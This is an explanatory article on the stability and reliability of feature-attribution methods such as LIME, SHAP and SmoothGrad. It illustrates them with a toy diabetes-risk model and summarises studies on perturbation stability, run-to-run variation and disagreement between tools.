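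Ju and colleagues reply that keeping the same class guarantees very little. A classifier that chose between two classes at random would repeat its answer half the time. A and B are a stronger example because their scores are also identical.

People may also expect two inputs to get similar explanations because the inputs look alike to them. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64% of cases. If a model can answer without using the question, a reader's sense that two sentences mean the same thing is weak evidence that the model processes them in the same way.

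Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already raised this objection to their own measure. They ask whether an explanation should include background noise in an image if the model relies on that noise for some inputs but not others, and they answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer debugging the model should see everything that influenced the output. Someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled, such as diabetes, needs the aspects that matter consistently, so the explanation may have to be *more* stable than the model.

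Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, measured stability by dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the model's behaviour instead of the change in the input. One version of the measure uses the model's output, and another uses the internal values that a neural network computes on the way to its output. They tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on three datasets, with 100 test points and 50 altered copies of each. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on average.

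The output version fails for A and B because their outputs are equal. The formula then divides by a tiny constant, included only to prevent division by zero, so the pair looks extremely unstable. The internal version could detect that a network processes the two patients differently, but computing it requires access to the network, which a user of a model-agnostic tool may not have.

Stable explanations can still be inaccurate. In the results from the 20 datasets, the most stable method ranked the features least accurately. In the extreme case, a tool that gave every patient 0.4 for glucose and 0.4 for BMI would have a perfect Lipschitz estimate of zero but would be useless. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless argues that explanations which survive small changes should help researchers find faithful ones, though it concedes that the result may depend on how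 researchers measure faithfulness.

The dispute is about changes that come from the model. No one defends jumps caused by the edge of a bin or by too few samples, so it makes sense to rule those out first. The explanations for patients A and B are both correct, and making them more alike would not show the doctor the most important fact, that a threshold lies between the two patients.

### Smoothing the model

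A smoother model has more stable explanations. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analysed methods that remove features, including single-feature removal, LIME and Shapley values. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input. If the tool uses fixed reference values or independent replacement, their results imply for Shapley values that

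$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \|x - x'\|_2$$

where $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $d$ is the number of features. Every prediction in the calculation moves by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. An attribution is an average of differences between two such predictions, so it moves at most twice as far. The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from combining $d$ attributions into one distance.

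The toy model jumps, so no finite $L$ exists and the formula promises nothing. But suppose the effect of glucose rose steadily from 116 to 136 mg/dL instead of jumping at 126. With C's values as the reference, the Shapley values would be:

| Glucose threshold | A: glucose | A: BMI | B: glucose | B: BMI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 126 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| Steady rise from 116 to 136 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

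The ratio falls to a tenth of its former value, but the result is a different model with different predictions. Somebody with a glucose of 120 and a BMI of 24 now has a predicted risk of 0.26 instead of 0.1. That may well be an improvement, since real diabetes risk is unlikely to jump at a single reading, but only people who can retrain the model have this option.

Conditional replacement, which keeps altered records realistic, can weaken the guarantee. Lin and colleagues show that $L$ then becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ measures how quickly the plausible replacements change as the other features change. For two features with bell-shaped distributions, a standard deviation of 1 and an output of at most 1, the extra term is about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 10 at a correlation of 0.99. These are upper limits and the actual instability may be smaller,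 but they suggest that making altered records more realistic can make explanations less stable.

### Smoothing the explanation

A user who can't change the model can average its explanations over nearby copies of the patient. If the copies of A and B have glucose readings spread evenly within 10 mg/dL of the original, 55% of A's copies and 45% of B's are above the threshold. The averaged Shapley values are 0.22 and 0.58 for A and 0.18 and 0.62 for B. These match the second row of the table because averaging the explanations here amounts to explaining a smoothed version of the model.

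Averaging makes the explanations less faithful, because the model itself hasn't changed. B's glucose now gets credit of 0.18, although changing B's glucose alone never affects the prediction. Averaging only within 1 mg/dL would keep the explanations faithful but leave them as far apart as before. To bring the explanations for A and B closer, the average has to extend across the threshold, and then it describes patients on both sides.

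*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, 2022) uses medians instead, in a method called MeTFA that also gives a confidence interval for each attribution. MeTFA greatly reduced instability while keeping the original method's faithfulness. A median is good at discarding a few extreme results, but a plain median over the same copies would not change the explanation for A or B, because most copies of each point have the same explanation as the point itself.

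### A LIME variant with a guarantee

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Sushant Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that C-LIME, a modified LIME that works only with continuous features, is stable. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the instance, runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear formula to the outputs. It does not use bins, distance weights or a limit on the number of features.

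With enough copies, C-LIME's coefficients settle at

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}\bigl(a, f(a)\bigr)$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy, $f$ is the model and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the noise. If the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the coefficient for a feature is its covariance with the output divided by $\sigma^2$. SmoothGrad converges to the same answer, although it averages gradients and never fits a formula. The link is Stein's lemma, a result about bell-shaped distributions which connects a function's average slope to its covariance with its input.

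The equality between SmoothGrad and C-LIME holds only if the model has no jumps. In the toy model, the gradient is zero on both sides of each threshold, so SmoothGrad would give every feature a score of zero for every patient. C-LIME's scores would still reflect that perturbed copies with lower readings tend to have lower predicted risk.

If the steepest slope of the model is $\nabla f_{\max}$, the Lipschitz constant of both explanations is at most

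$$\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit, whatever the number of features. The toy model has no steepest slope, but C-LIME's coefficients are easy to work out for it anyway. With noise of 10 mg/dL for glucose and 2 units for BMI, the change in risk per standard deviation of noise is:

| Patient | Glucose | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 |

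The explanations are now almost the same. As with averaged Shapley values, B's glucose gets credit because some of the copies have a BMI below 30, where glucose does matter. The coefficients are also average slopes, so they don't add up to the difference between the patient's risk and C's.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks trained on an artificial dataset and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping visits. They explained each test record and ten slightly altered copies. The largest difference between the explanations approached zero as the number of noisy samples grew, and SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than C-LIME to reach that point. Less noise also made the explanations stable with fewer samples. This result is compatible with the formula, despite appearing to contradict it, because the formula describes explanations after unlimited sampling.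 With a limited number of samples, explanations also vary by chance, and narrower noise reduces that variation.

### Fitting the boundary

ABLE, proposed by Khadka and colleagues, finds where the model's predicted class changes near the instance. It makes up to 150 slightly noisy copies of the instance and pushes each one just far enough to flip the predicted class, then pushes the result back until the class flips again. Each copy thus yields a pair of points, one on each side of the decision boundary. A logistic regression fitted to all the pairs provides the explanation.

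For patient B, most pairs would straddle a BMI of 30. For patient A, many would lie near the corner where glucose is 126 and BMI is 30, because both have to fall before the prediction changes. Copies of either patient that land on the other side of the glucose threshold would produce the kind of pair typical of the other patient, so the explanations should change gradually from A to B.

Khadka and colleagues compared four versions of ABLE with LIME and three of its variants, on six datasets with three neural networks each:

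| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Stability (top-five overlap) | Seconds per explanation | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, fastest version | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes |
| ABLE, highest-fidelity version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.4 to 3.8 | Yes |
| ABLE, model-agnostic version | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.1 to 4.1 | No |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 0.2 | No |
| GLIME, a LIME variant | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.2 | No |

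The gain in stability is small. Three of the four versions need the network's gradients. The fourth, which works with any model, scored 0.901, just below GLIME's 0.903, although Khadka and colleagues write that every version beat the alternatives.

ABLE's apparent gain in fidelity is much larger, but some of it may reflect easier test points, because each method was tested on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to match the model within a distance of 0.2, while the other methods had to match it over whatever region they normally sample. On one network trained on the census data, LIME had higher fidelity, at 0.95 compared with 0.87 for the best version of ABLE.

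ABLE also differs in which part of the model's behaviour it explains. For a patient with a glucose of 250 and a BMI of 24, it would describe the model's behaviour around a glucose of 126, where the prediction changes, rather than around the patient's own reading of 250. This is useful to somebody who wants a different outcome, but less useful for finding out whether the model does anything strange at very high readings.

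### Combining explanations

Averaging the results of several methods does not always cancel out their weaknesses. For A, single-feature removal gives 0 and 0 and Shapley values give 0.4 and 0.4, so the average is 0.2 and 0.2. For B, both methods give 0 and 0.8. The ratio between A and B is 8 for single-feature removal, 5.7 for Shapley values and 6.3 for the average. The average is therefore more stable than single-feature removal but less stable than Shapley values, and its attributions for A, unlike the Shapley values, do not add up to the 0.8 that needs explaining.

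In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) assume, as a property of their stability score, that a combination of explanation methods never scores higher than its best member. Their experiments are consistent with this. The assumption holds when all the methods respond to the same jump in the model, but averaging two methods with unrelated random errors could score higher than either. They combined three methods that need access to a neural network and left out LIME and SHAP because these are known to be unstable, so their results don't show how well a combination of perturbation methods would work.

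In their 2025 paper, Vascotto and colleagues averaged explanations of three different *models*: a neural network, a random forest and a method that classifies a record by its nearest neighbours. On the white wine data, the network's explanations scored 93% for stability and the averaged explanations scored 67%. Averaging also loses more fidelity here, because an average over three models doesn't describe how any one of them made its prediction.

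The stability score may be more useful as a warning than as something to maximize. The 2024 paper also predicts a record's score from the scores of similar records. If a record's own score is at least 0.80 but the predicted score is lower, the paper labels the explanation "uncertain". On the census data, 63% of explanations were robust, 7% uncertain and 30% not robust.

To check the scores, Vascotto and colleagues trained three neural networks of different sizes and compared the classes they predicted. On home-equity credit applications, all three agreed for 82% of the records that had a score of at least 0.80, but for only 56% of the others. On a dataset of dried beans, agreement was about 95% in both groups. On a dataset of mushrooms, about 99% of explanations fell below the 0.80 threshold for robustness, although all three networks classified every training record correctly.

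## Why explanations differ between runs, settings and tools

An explanation can change even when the patient, the model and the prediction stay the same. The tool may have drawn different random numbers, or someone may have changed a setting or used a different tool. *Run-to-run stability* is how little an explanation changes when the same tool explains the same instance again.

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because its fit gives more weight to perturbed copies close to the instance. They did not support this with a measurement.

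In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data with eight features and used a small decision tree to divide it into six regions, with three features deciding the answer in each. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point per region and ran LIME 100 times on each point. The three features LIME selected varied between runs. In several regions, it also favoured the features that separate the regions over those that decide the answer inside them. For one of the points, LIME missed the right features in 100 runs at the default sampling distance but found them when it drew its perturbed copies from a tenth of that distance.

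LIME's explanations were stable in other cases. For a newsgroup message about encryption, it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For two criminal defendants, it consistently chose the same features, including age and race. One or two convenient examples are therefore weak evidence of whether explanations are stable.

### Two runs for patient A

The running example shows how a tool can be noisy for one patient and steady for another. Suppose a program estimates Shapley values by sampling orderings of the features, with C's values as the reference. For patient A, each sample for glucose is either 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, and the same is true for BMI. An average of 100 samples is typically off by about 0.04, so two runs might look like this:

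| | Glucose | BMI | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.42 | 0.38 | Glucose |
| Second run | 0.38 | 0.42 | BMI |

For patient B, every sample is 0 for glucose and 0.8 for BMI, so all runs agree exactly.

More samples would bring both of A's attributions closer to 0.4, but the top feature would still change between runs about half the time, because the true values are equal. Whether this counts as instability depends on the measure:

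| Measure | What it compares | Result for A's two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The sizes of the attributions | 0.06, which looks small |
| Rank correlation | The order of all the features, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed) | −1 |
| Overlap of the top feature | Features on both lists divided by features on either | 0 |
| Overlap of the top two features | The same | 1 |

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, take a different approach. They run a tool many times, estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions, and measure how far apart two features' distributions are:

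$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(x), q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x), q(x))\,dx}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions. The result is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A's glucose and BMI score 0, which is correct because their order is arbitrary, and B's glucose and BMI score 1. A reader can rely on a ranking down to position $k$ if every pair among the top $k$ features scores above a threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9.

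### Running SHAP again

In a study from January 2026, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each instance five times with the same trained model. Each run used a fresh draw of 100 background rows, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. They then compared all ten pairs of runs for each instance. The results for one type of neural network were:

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with a different leading feature |
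|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| Census income | 8 | 24% | Not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 43% |

The distance measure showed almost none of this. Hwang and colleagues compared the distances with those between randomly generated explanations, and the share that exceeded this reference rounded to 0% on every dataset. Many attributions were small and close together, so tiny changes reordered them, as with patient A.

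A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The model gave one applicant in the German data a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history as the top three. Over the five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. This was an extreme case, since the typical applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

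Conti and colleagues reached a more favourable result for SHAP in August. They ran each tool 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets, and compared how far down the ranking was reliable. For random forests, the comparison between SHAP and LIME came out as follows:

| Dataset | SHAP at least as reliable as LIME | LIME at least as reliable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% of instances | 0% |
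| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile phone prices | 96% | 16% |

(The rows can add up to more than 100% because ties count for both.)

On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run. That seems to contradict the 30% in the January study, which also used a diabetes dataset. The difference probably comes from the background data, which Conti and colleagues appear to have kept the same throughout, whereas Hwang and colleagues redrew it each time. With only eight features, Hwang's program could try all 256 combinations, so nearly all the remaining randomness came from drawing the background rows. When Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set as the background, the changes on the diabetes data fell to about zero. The claim that SHAP is steadier than LIME should therefore be limited to cases where the background stays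 the same.

A small version of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose the software draws two of the four example patients as the background for B:

| Background | B: glucose | B: BMI |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and D, or B and D | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| C and D | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| All four | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Each row is an exact calculation, so the differences would shrink only with a larger background, not with more combinations of features. On the Give Me Some Credit data, raising the background from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. With 100 rows, explaining the predictions for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per person. With 1,600 rows, it would take about two and a half minutes per person at the same speed.

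Explanations differ more when there are many features, because the program can then try only a sample of the combinations. On a heartbeat dataset with 278 features, the sets of top three features differed in about 80% of pairs.

### Bins and image patches

Patel's November 2026 study rounded people's ages before giving them to a fixed model. Depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a change in SHAP's attribution for age larger than 95% of the changes between reruns. Yet the typical rank correlation between explanations before and after rounding never fell below 0.979. A rank measure alone would have missed these changes, just as a distance measure alone missed changes in the January study.

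The appropriate measure depends on whether people read the explanation as a shortlist of features or want to know how much a feature such as age mattered.

The rounding had almost no effect on LIME's fidelity score, with the median R² staying between 0.543 and 0.545. Turning LIME's own binning back on raised the median to about 0.62, but the formula then used ranges of age instead of age itself.

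For images, the equivalent choice is how to divide the picture into patches. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this in September on a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Two standard methods, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels that look alike. The researchers compared these with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page and averaged the rank correlations between runs:

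| Patches | Run-to-run rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to patches that match the layout of a page. The number of patches also matters, because LIME has to estimate one coefficient for each. A 4 × 4 grid has only 16 patches, while a fine grid has hundreds and needs many more copies. The last row supports this, since adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the explanations less stable than SLIC's.

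The patches also determine what an explanation can reveal. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research had shown that models use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as patches, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Because the codes are small, SLIC tends to merge them with the blank paper around them. An analyst who used only SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut, even after running LIME many times.

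### Do LIME's weights help or hurt?

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute LIME's instability to the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues had credited with making it robust. Suppose an image has 20 patches and the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, is 0.25. In their version of the formula, each patch switched off multiplies a perturbed copy's weight by $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. A typical copy has ten patches off and a weight of around $10^{-70}$, and only about one copy in 50,000 has fewer than two patches off.

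When nearly all the perturbed copies of the input have almost no weight, LIME's small penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero. Chance then has a large influence on the order of the coefficients.

Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten different random seeds on 100 photographs. LIME weights each perturbed copy of a photograph by its similarity to the original, and a width setting controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops. At a width of 0.25, the overlap between the top 20 patches from different runs was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. Turning off the weights made the explanations more stable.

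The tiny weights result from measuring distance by the *number* of patches switched off. LIME's released software uses the *share* instead, so a copy with half its patches off still has a weight of 0.50 at the default width. The argument is sound for a kernel this narrow, but it doesn't show that ordinary users of the software have the problem.

GLIME's remedy is to draw the copies close to the original in the first place and give them all equal weight. In the version most like LIME, each patch stays on with probability

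$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With unlimited copies, this gives the same answer as LIME, but it should get there much sooner. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

Taken literally, however, the formula doesn't work at a width of 0.25. The chance of switching off a given patch is then about one in nine million, so 400 copies of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be identical to the original. With no differences between the copies, the fit would give every patch the same score every time. At a width of 1, the chance is 27% and the method makes sense. Another version of GLIME avoids this problem by adding random noise to the image instead of switching patches off.

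DLIME, another variant of LIME, removes the randomness by replacing the random copies with real training records similar to the instance, but Tan and colleagues warn that these records may not represent the model's local behaviour well. OptiLIME, a variant that Visani and others proposed in 2020, searches for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while keeping the fit at a level the user has chosen. For patient A, R² does not exceed 0.67 at any width, so a user who asked for 0.8 would get no acceptable explanation, which would be a useful warning.

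### Testing a ranking before relying on it

More samples reduce noise, but the number needed to settle a ranking depends on how close the features are. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the number of samples per feature as

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 \left(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two estimated attributions, $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of their samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. The variance for each of patient A's features is 0.16. If their attributions were 0.1 apart, about 120 samples per feature would be enough to tell which was larger. If they were 0.01 apart, it would take about 12,300. Since they are equal, no number is enough.

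Goldwasser and Hooker's test compares the attribution of the top-ranked feature with that of every feature below it, allowing for the sampling error in each. If the first attribution is significantly larger than all the others, the test moves on to the second, and it stops at the first failure. The output is the number of positions that a reader can rely on, which may be zero.

They applied the test to neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 instances from each and 50 runs per instance. The share of runs with a wrong verdict never exceeded the chosen error rate. On the German Credit data, the test typically confirmed only the top position at the 5% level. It confirmed no positions for more than a quarter of the applicants, and six for one applicant.

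A program can also keep sampling until the ranking passes the test. Simply repeating the test is flawed, because each check is another chance for a wrong ranking to pass. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the program checks. When StableSHAP fails to separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, using the formula above to decide how many. It therefore spends little time on features that are clearly ahead or clearly unimportant. SPRT-SHAP usually ran out of samples when ranking the top five features, while StableSHAP succeeded and kept its errors within the limit.

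An alternative is to report a range for each attribution. Slack and others developed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that give a *credible interval*, a range that contains the value with a stated probability. Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of these intervals did not cover changes in ranking. Their own method, which requires no new theory, is to run SHAP five times and report each feature's median attribution, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it made the top three. The applicant with the 94% risk would then see that no feature was reliably in the top three, instead of receiving one of the five lists as if it were the only explanation.

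### When two tools disagree

Explanations can differ even after all the noise is gone. Each row of this table is an exact calculation for the toy model:

| Method | A: glucose | A: BMI | B: glucose | B: BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| LIME, default width | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values, compared with C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values, compared with all four patients | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

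The first three methods agree about B but disagree about A, because either of A's two features can substitute for the other. The results in the last row differ because they come from comparing each patient with a different group.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They mainly counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features differed, came in a different order, or had opposite signs. Twenty-four thought the sizes of the attributions couldn't be compared between tools, which is reasonable because the tools calculate different quantities.

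The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. They kept sampling until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more samples than usual, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreements they found. When ranking the words that mattered most to a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of tools agreed on fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches. The tools tended to disagree more on datasets with more features and on more complex models, although a longer list of features also gives them more opportunities to differ.

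In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Kernel SHAP was a popular choice. A data scientist in the interviews described a loan that a model had refused. In one tool's explanation, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other's it counted against. The data scientist would trust the model only if given the first explanation. Choosing the more sensible explanation is risky, because if the model does use bankruptcy in a strange way, the explanation should expose that.

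When tools explain the same prediction differently, a good way to decide between them is to run the model on a few altered records. The same test helps when two similar patients get different explanations. With hundreds of features, nobody can try every combination, but a user can test the few on which the tools differ most.

The January 2026 study showed that SHAP's explanations can differ between runs, so comparing one LIME run with one SHAP run mixes differences between the methods with noise. Running each tool several times first would separate the two. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model that lets developers adjust how much the tools disagree. This could be useful to a developer who wants consistent explanations, but it replaces the model and doesn't settle which explanation of the original was right. Agreement is also limited evidence of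 accuracy, since two tools that both test a model on impossible patients can make the same mistake.

### Repeatable and wrong

Single-feature removal with fixed reference values and Prospector's scan both give patient A's glucose and BMI a score of zero on every run. These explanations would score perfectly on any measure of run-to-run stability, even though they miss glucose and BMI, the two features that matter.

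Even a noisy tool returns identical explanations on every run if it always starts from the same random seed, because it draws the same perturbed copies of the input. This helps anyone who needs to reproduce a result, but it doesn't bring the explanation closer to the true value, and users can no longer see the uncertainty by running the tool again.

Replacing the background data with a summary has a subtler effect. K-means, a common shortcut, replaces the training set with a small number of typical points. In the January study, it greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, 89% of the explanations made with K-means differed in their top three features from those made with the full training set. With 100 randomly chosen rows, 6% differed.

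In the running example, averaging the four patients' features gives a hypothetical patient with a glucose of 123 and a BMI of 28. The model predicts a risk of 0.1 for this patient, although the four real patients' average risk is 0.7. A tool that used only the hypothetical patient as its background would attribute 0.8 to B's BMI in every run, which is correct for that comparison, whereas comparing B with the four real patients gives 0.3.

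The document study has a similar result. The 4 × 4 grid produced the most repeatable explanations, but the text boxes did better when the researchers tested whether the highlighted regions drove the prediction. They blacked out the regions from most to least important and averaged the model's confidence across the steps, so a lower score is better. The text boxes scored 0.03 and the grid 0.13. Quickshift, the least repeatable method, also did better than the grid, with a score of 0.07.

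Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect such errors, since a tool that always returned the same arbitrary but distinct numbers would get a perfect score. Significance tests have the same limitation. Goldwasser and Hooker judged a ranking correct if it matched the one most runs produced, so passing their test means only that more sampling is unlikely to change the ranking. The tool may still have used unsuitable reference values or changed the wrong features together.
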